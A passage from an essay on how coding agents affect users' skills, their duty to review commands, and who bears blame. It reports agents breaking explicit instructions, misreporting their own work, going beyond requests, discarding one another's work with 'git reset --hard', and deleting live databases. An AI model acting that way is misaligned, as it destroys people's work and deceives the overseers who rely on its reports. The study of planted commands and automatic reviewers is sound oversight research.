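The participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment didn't already know Trio, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment had never seen the game before, so both groups missed a chance to learn rather than losing a skill they had. An administrator who has deleted files from the command line for 15 years may forget very little when an agent takes over, so these results are more relevant to people who are still learning. The comprehension results do apply to her, though, because however skilled she is, she won't know what is in a script she didn't read.

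Longer studies in other professions are more reassuring. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the senior ones did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of their results were either good or poor. Yao also cites a study of call-centre workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When their AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. In both studies, people used AI for advice or drafts and remained closely involved in the work, so the results may not hold for people who approve an agent's actions without reading them.

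None of these researchers followed experienced users through months of approving an agent's shell commands and then tested the users without the agent. Shen and Tamkin call for studies that use agents and last for months, and Balepur and colleagues suggest repeating comprehension tests over a series of projects. Such studies would be hard to run because it would be difficult to keep a comparison group away from AI for half a year. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the session lasted about an hour.

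A good test would start with administrators who already know their commands. Researchers would measure how well they write commands and spot dangerous ones, then assign some to work with an agent and the others to keep typing their own. They could require some of the agent group to explain each command before approving it. Six months later, everyone would take the same kind of test without AI, including diagnosing and repairing an unfamiliar fault. Comparing the people who explained their commands with the others would show how much practice careful review gives.

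## Does it matter if users can no longer write the commands themselves?

If such a test found that administrators who use agents forget how to write commands, the loss would harm them only if they still needed the skill. Programmers have given up a similar skill before without much regret.

### The case for letting the skill go

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language, the numeric instructions that a computer carries out directly, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. John Backus led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, which translated programs written in FORTRAN into machine language. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that programmers were sure nobody could automate efficient programming. Backus (1976) wrote that many had come to see themselves as a priesthood, with skills too complex for ordinary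 people.

IBM distributed the compiler in April 1957. By autumn 1958 it was producing more than half the machine instructions for the 66 or so computers it was made for. Its output often astonished its builders, with jumps that matched nothing in the original program. People used it anyway because the results were right.

*LLMs are compilers* argues that skill in assembly became irrelevant once compilers were good enough, and that code in languages such as Python is now similarly becoming the output of requests in English. On this view, a user who has forgotten the options of `find` is no worse off than a programmer who can't write assembly. She can look up the syntax or ask the agent, and spend her time deciding what to build and whether it works.

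Some skilled people already work this way. Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code by hand for eight months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

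That figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't show that engineers write less by hand. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and 20% of eight times as much is 1.6 times the old amount. Some employees say they have stopped writing code altogether. But they learned to program before they had agents, so their experience shows only that an expert can stop writing code and stay productive, at least for some months.

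### How far is an agent like a compiler?

A common objection is that a compiler gives the same output every time, while a model may answer the same request differently. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of "add error handling", a request that could produce any of several designs. *I still care about the code* (2025) makes a similar objection. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* replies that engineers have always built things from unreliable parts.

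Variation in the model's output hardly matters to someone approving a command, because the command's effect doesn't depend on what else the model might have proposed. An agent that turned "clean up old branches" into a deletion on the shared server every time would be repeatable, but the deletion would be just as harmful. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* also rejects the compiler comparison without relying on the objection that a model's output varies.

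A more important difference is that a compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote. If it doesn't, it has a bug, and fixing the bug helps everyone who uses the compiler. FORTRAN's compiler had plenty of bugs. Backus describes months of telegrams and phone calls from users, and correction cards that his team sent to every installation. Partly for this reason, Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that reliable compilers are more than pieces of code and are the work of a whole software community. An agent's misreading of a word like "old" can't be corrected for everyone in this way, because the next user may mean something else by it.

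Trail of Bits tried to make the concern concrete by asking three leading models to translate a small function from C into Python. The function adds one to a number. All three produced the obvious translation, and none mentioned that C integers have a maximum size while Python's can keep growing. The example is weaker than it looks, because C's rules allow anything to happen when a number gets too big, so the translation was acceptable under those rules. It would be wrong only if the programmer had relied on what one compiler did at the limit. The code doesn't show whether the programmer did, so a human translator would have had the same difficulty.

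Instructions in English leave much more unspecified than instructions in C. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued long before language models that formal notation is a privilege, because it rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. A programmer who uses a compiler has already written precise instructions herself. When her program goes wrong, she can read the source code to see what she told the machine to do, and O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out that this makes debugging possible.

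When a user makes a vague request about "old branches", the agent writes a command that specifies exactly which branches and on which machine. Reading that command is therefore more like reading a program's source code, which programmers never stopped doing, than like reading the machine code a compiler produces.

### What goes wrong in real sessions

If agents mostly made translation errors, users could expect to stop checking once the models improved, as programmers stopped checking the output of compilers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. A model found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and gave each episode one or more labels.

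| What the agent did | All sessions | Command-line sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% | 4.3% |

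Faulty code and malformed commands are the errors most like a compiler's. They account for at most 13% of the episodes in command-line sessions, about half as many as misread intentions. In one misreading, a developer asked for pagination, meaning buttons for moving between pages, and got a page that scrolled endlessly.

The true share of translation errors is probably higher, because Tang and colleagues could count only problems that developers complained about in writing, and a developer who sees a small coding mistake may just fix it. But the trend also weakens the comparison with compilers. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of problems fell, and failures to follow instructions made up a growing share of those that remained, while the share of faulty code fell. Agents may become nearly as dependable as compilers at producing working code and still do something the user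 didn't ask for.

In most of these episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and only 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. A user can also notice, without remembering any syntax, that she got scrolling instead of buttons.

### A specification that leaves nothing open

In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) try to make the comparison true. In their language, the programmer writes only a specification, a precise statement of what the result must be. A model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program called a verifier checks the proof.

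To get the largest number in a list, the programmer writes that the result must be in the list and that no number in the list may be larger than it. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 fits. Without the requirement that the result be in the list, 8 or 100 would fit as well. The system would then reject the specification, because it demands a proof that for any valid input *x* and any two outputs *a* and *b*,

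if *a* and *b* both satisfy the specification for *x*, then *a* = *b*

The model must also prove that some output exists for every valid input, which catches specifications that contradict themselves. After that, the model can no longer influence what the program computes. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people would almost never need to read the code, though they warn that the model still influences how fast the code runs and that a bug in the verifier would leave the user unprotected. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) takes the same view of inspecting verified code. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of work on models and compilers, still ranks correctness as the most critical open problem.

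The programmer has to know exactly what she wants and write it down. That is worthwhile when two lines replace a long program, but less so for a shell command. Stating "delete `notes-old.txt`" precisely means specifying that this file is gone and every other file is unchanged, which takes longer to write than `rm notes-old.txt`. A precise request to clean up branches would name the branches and the machine, so the user would have to make the decisions she hoped to leave to the agent.

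### Four skills and one command

"Being able to write commands" covers several abilities, and a user can lose them separately. Suppose the disk of a small online shop is full, and an agent proposes

`find /srv/shop -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

to remove old logs, the files in which programs record what they have done.

To write this line, the owner would have to remember that `-mtime +30` selects files that haven't changed for more than 30 days. She can find that in the manual in a minute, so forgetting it matters little. Malouf (2026), a software engineer with more than a decade of experience, describes such a loss in *Stack Underflow*. During a coding test, he could have taught the solution to someone else but couldn't write it in Java.

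To review the command, she has to predict its effect. `find` searches every folder inside the one it starts from, so this command would also delete the payment logs in `/srv/shop/accounts`. Files deleted this way don't go to the trash. She could look up these facts too, but she would have to suspect a danger first.

Suppose she approves the command and the disk is still full. The shop's program may still have the deleted files open, and the system won't free the space until the program closes them. Diagnosing this takes experience. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a programmer with more than 20 years of experience describes an agent that hit a memory error and raised the memory limit without checking why the program needed so much. Another time, an agent wrongly attributed a failed build to its settings, and she redirected it quickly because she had seen the real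 cause many times. But she needed only to pay attention to notice when an agent had misunderstood what she wanted built.

Tests can show users that a fix is bad even if they lack the skill to see it in the code, but finding the cause of a bug can still take an expert, as a case from Trail of Bits shows. A user's copy of one of the company's programs crashed, and Claude rewrote a complicated function to fix it. The program stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. Anyone who ran the tests would have seen them fail. An engineer found the real cause after some minutes of debugging. It was two files whose names differed only in capital letters. The owner of the shop can leave that kind of debugging to an expert, as the baker can with her website.

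Finally, she has to know what she wants. If her accountant needs the payment logs for a year, the command is wrong even if the agent wrote it well, and she can't learn that from a manual.

Users can therefore forget syntax with little harm, and a team can share the work of diagnosis. Anyone who reviews commands herself has to stay able to predict their effects and stay clear about her own aims. But people have usually learned to predict effects by writing commands and being surprised by what they did. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned no more by retyping code than by pasting it, so the typing is probably unnecessary, but people may still need the surprises.

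### When the agent is unavailable or wrong

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports on a workshop where computing educators argued that someone has to understand our systems in case AI tools become unavailable, for the same reason that we still have hammers and repair technicians.

The best reply is that users can rely on an agent to write commands, just as most people rely on someone else to repair their boilers. If an agent is down for 10 hours a year, a user who practises for an hour a week spends about 50 hours a year to save at most 10. She would do better to wait or switch to a competitor's agent. That reasoning holds for ordinary outages, but some emergencies also cut off access to the agent. A user whose server has lost its internet connection can't ask an agent that runs on another company's machines to restore it. Someone at her firm should be able to do that by hand,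 or at least have written instructions that don't depend on the agent.

More often, the agent is available but wrong. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a senior engineer who switched entirely to Claude Code and estimated that a week's task now took two days. Then features he had built with it crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He went back to writing most of his code by hand, as "the only way to properly understand it".

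One reader said he had been building new products with Claude Code all year, using a second company's agent to check its work, and that the products ran well and in some cases brought in revenue. Another reader had to redo most of the changes he had made with an agent to a complicated reinsurance system. People who comment on a blog aren't a representative sample, but these reports can both be true, because the right change to an old project may depend on facts that nobody wrote down, and a new project has little of that history.

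The engineer's remedy is also broader than his problem. He didn't understand particular code, and writing it by hand is a slow but dependable way to learn how it works. That doesn't mean he needed to remember the syntax. Reading code may not be enough to understand it, though. A third reader spent several days reviewing an agent's repair and got it through a strict review by colleagues, but a week later he could barely explain to his manager how it worked.

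### Where the next senior engineers come from

Newport also warns that junior developers who hand over their coding to AI will never become senior ones. If so, the shop owner's plan of calling an expert will work only until today's experts retire. A junior engineer who commented on Newport's article called his own problem "never-skilling". He said he had earned a good reputation by building prototypes quickly with AI but was struggling to get a higher-level job elsewhere.

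Defenders of agents can answer that each generation learns at the level where it works. Most programmers who grew up with compilers became senior without writing much assembly. The Thoughtworks programmer who corrected the failed build expects that newcomers who use AI will make the same mistakes she did and learn from them. Educators at the workshop proposed teaching students to read and criticise code much earlier. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which draws on expert roundtables, recommends teaching students to turn requirements into specifications that a computer can check.

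These are reasonable plans, but programmers who moved from assembly to C still had to write exact code every day, and could get it wrong. An agent can take over that work too. In the survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers using AI said they broke problems into parts less, used the debugger less and read less documentation. The survey also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, which is a problem for a curriculum built on it.

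Employers may not fix this on their own, because a company that pays a junior engineer to struggle with a problem an agent could solve in minutes may lose her to a rival once she is good. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026) notes that early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI already face measurable pressure on employment, though it predicts that engineering will broaden rather than shrink. Training seems the strongest of the three reasons for keeping the skill, but it is mainly a reason for beginners to write and repair commands for a few years, since an administrator with 15 years' experience already has that training.

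### Bargaining power

A worker might also want to keep a skill because employers pay for it. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* responds to Cherny's description of running five coding agents at once. Newport draws on Harry Braverman, a Marxist political economist who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that companies use technology to strip workers of skill and so make them easier to control. Newport thinks that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code, and that it will lead to fewer and worse-paid jobs. He adds that Cherny works for the company that sells the agent and probably owns shares in it.

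One of Newport's readers doubted that the work is easy, and predicted high demand for people with the judgement to run many agents and deliver reliable software. Another asked whether anyone who writes in C++ is deskilled because they don't use assembly. The history of FORTRAN gives this reply some support. Backus says a prime motive for IBM's project was to save on the labour of programmers, who cost at least as much as the computers they worked on. This is much as Braverman would have expected, but the profession grew enormously in the following decades because cheaper programming increased demand for it. Nobody knows yet whether agents will have the same effect.

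Pay depends on how scarce a skill is. If an agent can write `find` commands for a few cents, an administrator who can still write them gains little in a salary negotiation. She has a better claim to higher pay if she can tell when the agent is about to delete the wrong thing. Refusing to use agents wouldn't help her much either, since colleagues who do use them may produce more. As one reader pointed out, this competition can push every programmer towards an outcome none of them wants.

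Braverman's argument also applies to the seller of the agent. Newport writes that AI companies are cutting the subsidies that kept their tools cheap. A firm whose staff can't work without an agent has to pay the new price or move to another supplier. Competition protects the firm as long as there are several good suppliers.

### If automatic reviewers read better than people

Most of this assumes that users catch some dangerous commands by reading them, but Anthropic's paid testers missed 86.4% of the planted ones. The automatic reviewer missed 11%. If the two sets of misses were independent, the testers and the reviewer together would have stopped 90.5% of the planted commands (1 − 0.11 × 0.864), one or two more in every hundred than the reviewer alone. Once a reviewer is reliably better than the user at recognising dangerous commands, most users could let even the skill of predicting a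 command's effects fade, provided that someone keeps checking the reviewer.

Users would still have to make other judgements. *I still care about the code* breaks risk down into how likely an error is, how likely someone is to detect it, and how much harm it would do. A program can estimate the first two from past cases, but it can't tell how much a user would mind losing a folder of photographs unless she has left some evidence of it.

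People may not always have better judgement than models. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how each session turned out, compared these suggestions with what the human had done. It rated the model's suggestion higher in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly, so this doesn't show that models judge better in general, but it does suggest that they can learn to choose good next steps.

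Even if a model learns to guess what a user wants better than she can say it, it can't correctly guess a choice she hasn't made, such as whether to keep the payment logs for one year or seven. A correct guess also isn't permission to act. If she wants to cancel a colleague's job on a shared computer, that is still the colleague's decision.

An agent can put such choices to the user in plain language. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) describes a growing body of research on whether agents ask when a request is unclear. A user asked "Delete the branches on your machine only, or on the shared server too?" doesn't need to know `git push origin --delete`, but to answer sensibly she still has to know what the shared server is and whose work is on it.

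## Is reviewing the user's duty?

Most of the reasons given so far for reading an agent's commands concern the user's own files, skill and pay. The second argument is that she owes it to her colleagues to read a command before she approves it. If she doesn't know whose work is on a shared server, she can delete it with one careless approval.

### What the duty rests on

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches on a server she shares with ten colleagues. She chose the agent, and it works with her access. Anthropic's *How we approach security* states that Claude Code "only has the permissions you grant it". Only she knows which branches she meant. She saves half an hour if the job goes well, but if it goes badly, her colleagues lose work without having been asked.

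The user has a duty to review the agent's commands mainly because a mistake could harm her colleagues. Someone who lets an agent work on her own holiday photos without checking its commands may be foolish, but she wrongs nobody. The duty falls on the user rather than on a colleague because she gave the agent access, benefits from its work, and can compare the command with what she wanted.

Other people's losses also change the arithmetic of attention. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is harmful and that a careful reading of 15 seconds catches 60% of the harmful ones. If the average harmful command on the shared server costs each of the ten colleagues two hours, each reading saves them on average

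0.001 × 0.6 × 20 hours = 0.012 hours

or 43 seconds. A user who thinks only of her own time may do well to skip the prompt. Here she would save 15 seconds for herself at a cost of 43 seconds to other people.

The user can meet the duty to review a command without being able to write it, just as a driver can check the straps on a ladder that a friend has tied to her car's roof.

### How vendors and projects word it

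Anthropic puts its sentence about reviewing code and commands before approval under the heading "User responsibility". It also advises people who handle sensitive code or text from strangers to review every suggested change, verify edits to critical files, and run scripts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the scripts away from the real one. OpenAI's Codex also sends approval requests to the user by default, so she makes the decision at the same point.

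Anthropic's wording fits manual approval better than auto mode, where most commands don't go to the user for approval. The company's security documentation doesn't make clear who is responsible for a harmful action that the automatic reviewer approved.

Open-source projects have stricter rules. LLVM, which builds compilers and related tools, lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking another member to look at it. The contributor is always the author and is "fully accountable". Contributors should also be able to answer questions about their work, so maintainers can test whether they have reviewed it. Nobody can test a Claude Code user this way when they approve a command.

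LLVM adopted the policy after nuisance contributions rose during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. A person with an agent can produce a large change in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is worthless. LLVM calls such unreviewed work an "extractive contribution" because the sender shifts the work of checking onto the maintainers. It holds that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. LLVM therefore bases the duty on fairness to the maintainers, and a contributor who skips the review breaks it even if the code turns out to be fine.

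The same policy forbids agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for one bot that maintains build files. It also forbids using AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which LLVM sets aside so that newcomers can learn the code. The second rule protects that learning, so a project can require review and still take the worry about lost skill seriously.

People who submit a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add that line. The human submitter is responsible for "reviewing all AI-generated code" and takes full responsibility for the contribution. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting,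 where Sasha Levin promised to write something down but didn't commit to enforcing it.

Both projects regulate what people send to others. Neither has a rule about how closely a user should read a command on her own laptop, and their reasons apply to her only where her carelessness harms someone else.

### Nobody can read a million lines in 11 days

The main objection to a duty to review is that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, a principle philosophers sum up as "ought implies can". A novice can't judge a command she doesn't understand. A tired user with 200 approval prompts could read any one of them carefully, but perhaps not all 200.

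Evidence that users skim commands doesn't prove the objection that they can't review them carefully, because people often fail to do what they could have done. Most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, for example, even though they could keep to it. But the excuse is much harder to dispute when the obstacle is the amount of work.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner created it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate the Zig code into Rust, whose compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had kept causing crashes in Bun. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and he merged the result after 11 days.

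The old code had 535,496 lines without comments. If one person reads 300 lines an hour, that comes to

535,496 ÷ 300 ≈ 1,785 hours

or about 45 working weeks. The 11 days contained only 264 hours, nights included. The real task was bigger still, because the merged change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 3,364 hours of reading. The assumed speed hardly matters. At 3,000 lines an hour, far too fast to catch anything subtle, the merged lines would have taken 336 hours.

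### What the project checked instead

Sumner put much of his effort into the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide for turning common patterns in the old code into Rust, and read the guide himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. For example, in code that had compiled without errors, they caught a place where Bun released a block of memory that another library was still using and would later have released again.

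Bun also had unusually good tests. The team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new programs, and they made more than a million checks on each of the main systems. Sumner merged the change only after every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped. He also read "a lot of the code" next to the original. Since then, his team has run 11 rounds of automated security review on the code and has kept feeding generated input to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, to try to make them fail.

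By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but mean different things. In one case, the old code ran a necessary step inside a check called `assert`. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the released builds along with everything inside it, so the program worked for the developers but not for users. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference, so reading everything would have been a poor defence against the most common kind of mistake, even if someone had had the time.

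Sumner's account calls for some caution because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he can count only the faults that somebody has found. But the new version is in real use. Willison (2026), a blogger on programming and AI, found traces of the Rust code in Claude Code on his own machine. According to Sumner, Claude Code had used the new version since June, while Bun's other users could still get it only as a test release. Many people were therefore exposed to a decision they had no say in. Sumner owed them care, which he could show through tests but not by reading every line.

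A contributor who sent LLVM a change on these terms would break its rule. Sumner had more freedom because he runs the project, so he and his team would have to maintain the code themselves. Most projects also lack Bun's million checks, and a team with few tests can't use Bun to justify not reading the code.

Shell commands are harder to check this way than program code, because a deletion takes effect at once, while a faulty translation does no harm before it is merged. Two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to set aside and discard one another's unfinished work with commands such as `git reset HEAD --hard`. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid these commands. Some tests also used up the machine's resources. Sumner wrote that they "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran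 out of disk space and crashed several times.

### A duty to delegate with care

Even if the objection is right, people still have a duty not to take on a role they can't perform. Someone who can't swim has no duty to dive into a lake after a drowning child, but she does have a duty not to take a job as a lifeguard. If she takes the job anyway, her inability excuses her failure to dive in but not her decision to take the job.

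A user who can't review an agent's commands has to be careful about what she delegates to it. She shouldn't run a command if she can't judge it and couldn't undo its effects. She can also limit what the agent can access, keep a copy of anything she couldn't replace, and test the agent's work where a mistake would do little harm.

| | She can undo the result | She can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| She can judge the command | A quick look is enough | She should read it closely |
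| She can't judge the command | She can try it on a copy and inspect the result | She shouldn't run it |

Few people will find this unreasonable, because it requires a handful of decisions at the start instead of hundreds during the day. But the user can be wrong about what she can undo. A backup restores a deleted folder, but it doesn't help once a script has sent a password to a stranger. A backup that the agent can reach may also be lost along with the original data, as happened to PocketOS.

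The duty to limit what a command can reach also takes some knowledge. A beginner who doesn't know that `npm test` can run any command won't think to limit what it reaches. If "ought implies can" excuses her from judging commands, it may also excuse her from choosing good limits. Someone who knows more would then have to set them for her, and in practice that is the company that sold her the agent.

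### The server and the laptop

An expert who looks after the server of an online shop with 5,000 customers should read every command from her agent that changes live data, although she can skip folder listings. If the agent proposes a migration of the shop's database, she knows how to find out whether the command will reach the live database or the test copy. She can also run it on the test copy first and make sure that last night's backup works. The customers can do nothing to protect themselves, and most don't know that the agent exists.

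Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for people without technical training, tells readers not to let Claude do anything on their machines that they don't understand, and to say no when they aren't sure. The rule is demanding, but a novice can follow it because refusing takes no expertise. However, if she wants an agent to sort 4,000 photographs on her own laptop, following the rule strictly means refusing the script that would sort them, because she doesn't understand it.

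She could instead copy the photographs to an external disk, unplug it, let the agent work in a closed environment that holds only the photo folder, and then look at the result. She would read no code, but at worst she would lose an afternoon, so nobody else could reasonably ask more of her.

But few laptops hold only their owner's data. If the novice's also has a saved login for her employer's email and a list of clients' addresses, an unrestricted agent puts other people at risk, and she is less likely than the expert to foresee it. How much care she owes depends more on what the agent can access than on whether she is an expert. The expert is more to blame than the novice for approving a bad command that she could have recognised, though the novice is more to blame for agreeing to run the shop's server in the first place.

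### Who takes the blame

Making someone the reviewer doesn't settle who is at fault when she misses something. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology.

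One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less space to Airbus, which knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

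Elish doesn't deny that the operators in her cases made mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them.

Misplaced blame isn't inevitable. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators couldn't have known about the error, and blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months on them. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose a few famous accidents, so her article doesn't show how common misplaced blame is.

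Elish's account of how aviation authorities certify autopilots fits permission prompts closely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is recorded as at fault. By the same standard, an agent counts as working correctly if it displays a prompt, whether or not the user could understand the text. Elish also mentions Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve a lane change by using the turn signal. The signal would show that the driver had agreed to the manoeuvre, but it would be weak evidence that he had looked first.

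The comparison fits one of two users who lost their data, but not the other. Mike Wolak approved a command that, according to Docker, came without a warning of how far it would expand when it ran. He was in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators, who lacked an instrument reading they needed. Alexey Grigorev had turned off his prompts, overruled the agent's advice to keep two projects apart, and agreed to a command he understood. He controlled the decisions that mattered, so it was fair that he blamed himself.

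### Rules that put a person in charge

Green (2021) makes a related criticism of governments. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms that public agencies use, and found that people can't reliably do this. The policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and they let vendors and agency leaders shift blame to the staff who operate the algorithms.

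Green wants a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. A programmer with a coding agent doesn't need public review, but an employer could adopt the first step by checking whether its engineers catch bad commands at the speed it expects before it relies on them to do so. Anthropic's study with planted commands produced this kind of evidence, and manual approval did poorly.

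Weak oversight can still be worth having. Participants who approved each action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of the overreach. Green's criticism applies when a company gives an agent more power because someone is clicking "yes", but that person can't offset the added risk.

Unlike Anthropic's sentence on user responsibility, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts with the design of the system. Under its first paragraph, which DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under the fourth paragraph, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

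A user can be aware of a tendency and still not resist it. A notice that reads "You may be approving too quickly" would make her aware, but she might dismiss it as quickly as the other prompts. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for this problem between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them "asymmetric".

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

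Ordinary coding agents are probably outside Article 14 even after those dates. The high-risk uses that Holistic AI lists include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control, but not editing files or running commands. If a bank's programmers use an agent to write a credit-scoring system, the finished system is high-risk, but that doesn't make the agent high-risk. An agent that a company uses to rank job applicants might well be covered, because coverage depends on the use. So Article 14 is more useful here as a model than as a rule. A vendor that followed it voluntarily would have to ask whether people can judge a command from what the prompt shows them.

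### User, employer and vendor

One sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party knows and can change. The user knows what she wants and which of her files exist nowhere else, and she can usually see what the agent is asking to do. The agent's vendor can't know that a folder called `old` contains the only photographs of her grandmother. This makes her responsible for the access she grants, the limits she chooses, and the commands she could have judged.

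The vendor knows how often its model goes wrong and how often people notice. It also writes the prompt, chooses the default settings, and earns money from the agent. Anthropic has measured how rarely its testers refused a dangerous command, so it can't reasonably treat the user's reading as the main safeguard. It doesn't, since it offers a sandbox and used those results to argue for auto mode. But a vendor that makes an automatic reviewer the default is choosing for everyone who never opens the settings, and it should answer for a larger share of what the reviewer lets through.

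An employer can weaken the grounds for the user's duty to review. An employee who has to use an agent didn't choose it, and the company takes much of the benefit. The company also controls her deadlines, which passwords the agent can reach, and the backups. The chief technology officer at the company He and colleagues studied had told engineers to double their output, so the decision to read less came at least partly from management.

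Some employers may respond to the risk by requiring a senior engineer to sign off on everything that agents write. Suppose that one senior engineer signs for six colleagues, each of whom produces 500 lines a day with an agent. At 300 lines an hour she needs

6 × 500 ÷ 300 = 10 hours

of reading in a day that also has meetings in it. Her signature can't mean that she has read the code, so its main effect is to show whom to blame. Sign-off works if she has the hours, if she can send work back without having to defend the delay, and if the company accepts less output when she falls behind. Otherwise her employer has built a moral crumple zone and put its best engineer in it.

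One party's failure doesn't make another's any smaller, so the shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. Crane's company, PocketOS, could have kept the credential and the backups out of the agent's reach, and the agent's developers could have stopped it from using a credential meant for something else. Similarly, LLVM can hold a contributor fully accountable for a patch without excusing the company whose model wrote the bug.

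An employee who doesn't have time to review can still be accurate about what she did. If she writes "tests pass, code not read" next to her approval, the next person knows that the code still needs to be read, and her manager can't later claim to have thought she had read it.

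## How can tools and models keep users competent and in charge?

An employee who admits that she hasn't read the code warns her colleagues, but she doesn't make the code safer or learn anything about it. Tools can improve both safety and knowledge, though often not at the same time. A sandbox protects a user's documents even if she never learns a command. Requiring her to type every command herself would keep her in practice, but she might mistype one on a live server. Any remedy should therefore be judged on both the harm it prevents and the skill it preserves.

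### Limits and plans

The most common protection is a limit on which folders, services or networks an agent can reach. Wang and colleagues found such limits in 16 of the 21 agents they studied, and permission prompts in 15. A limit keeps working even when the user is tired or doesn't understand a command.

Somebody still has to set the sandbox's limits well. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox that let the agent write to live data during a development task. They also note that limits tend to loosen, because each "always allow" widens them and no product has a principled way to tighten them again. Approvals that expired after a week might help, though users would see a few more prompts.

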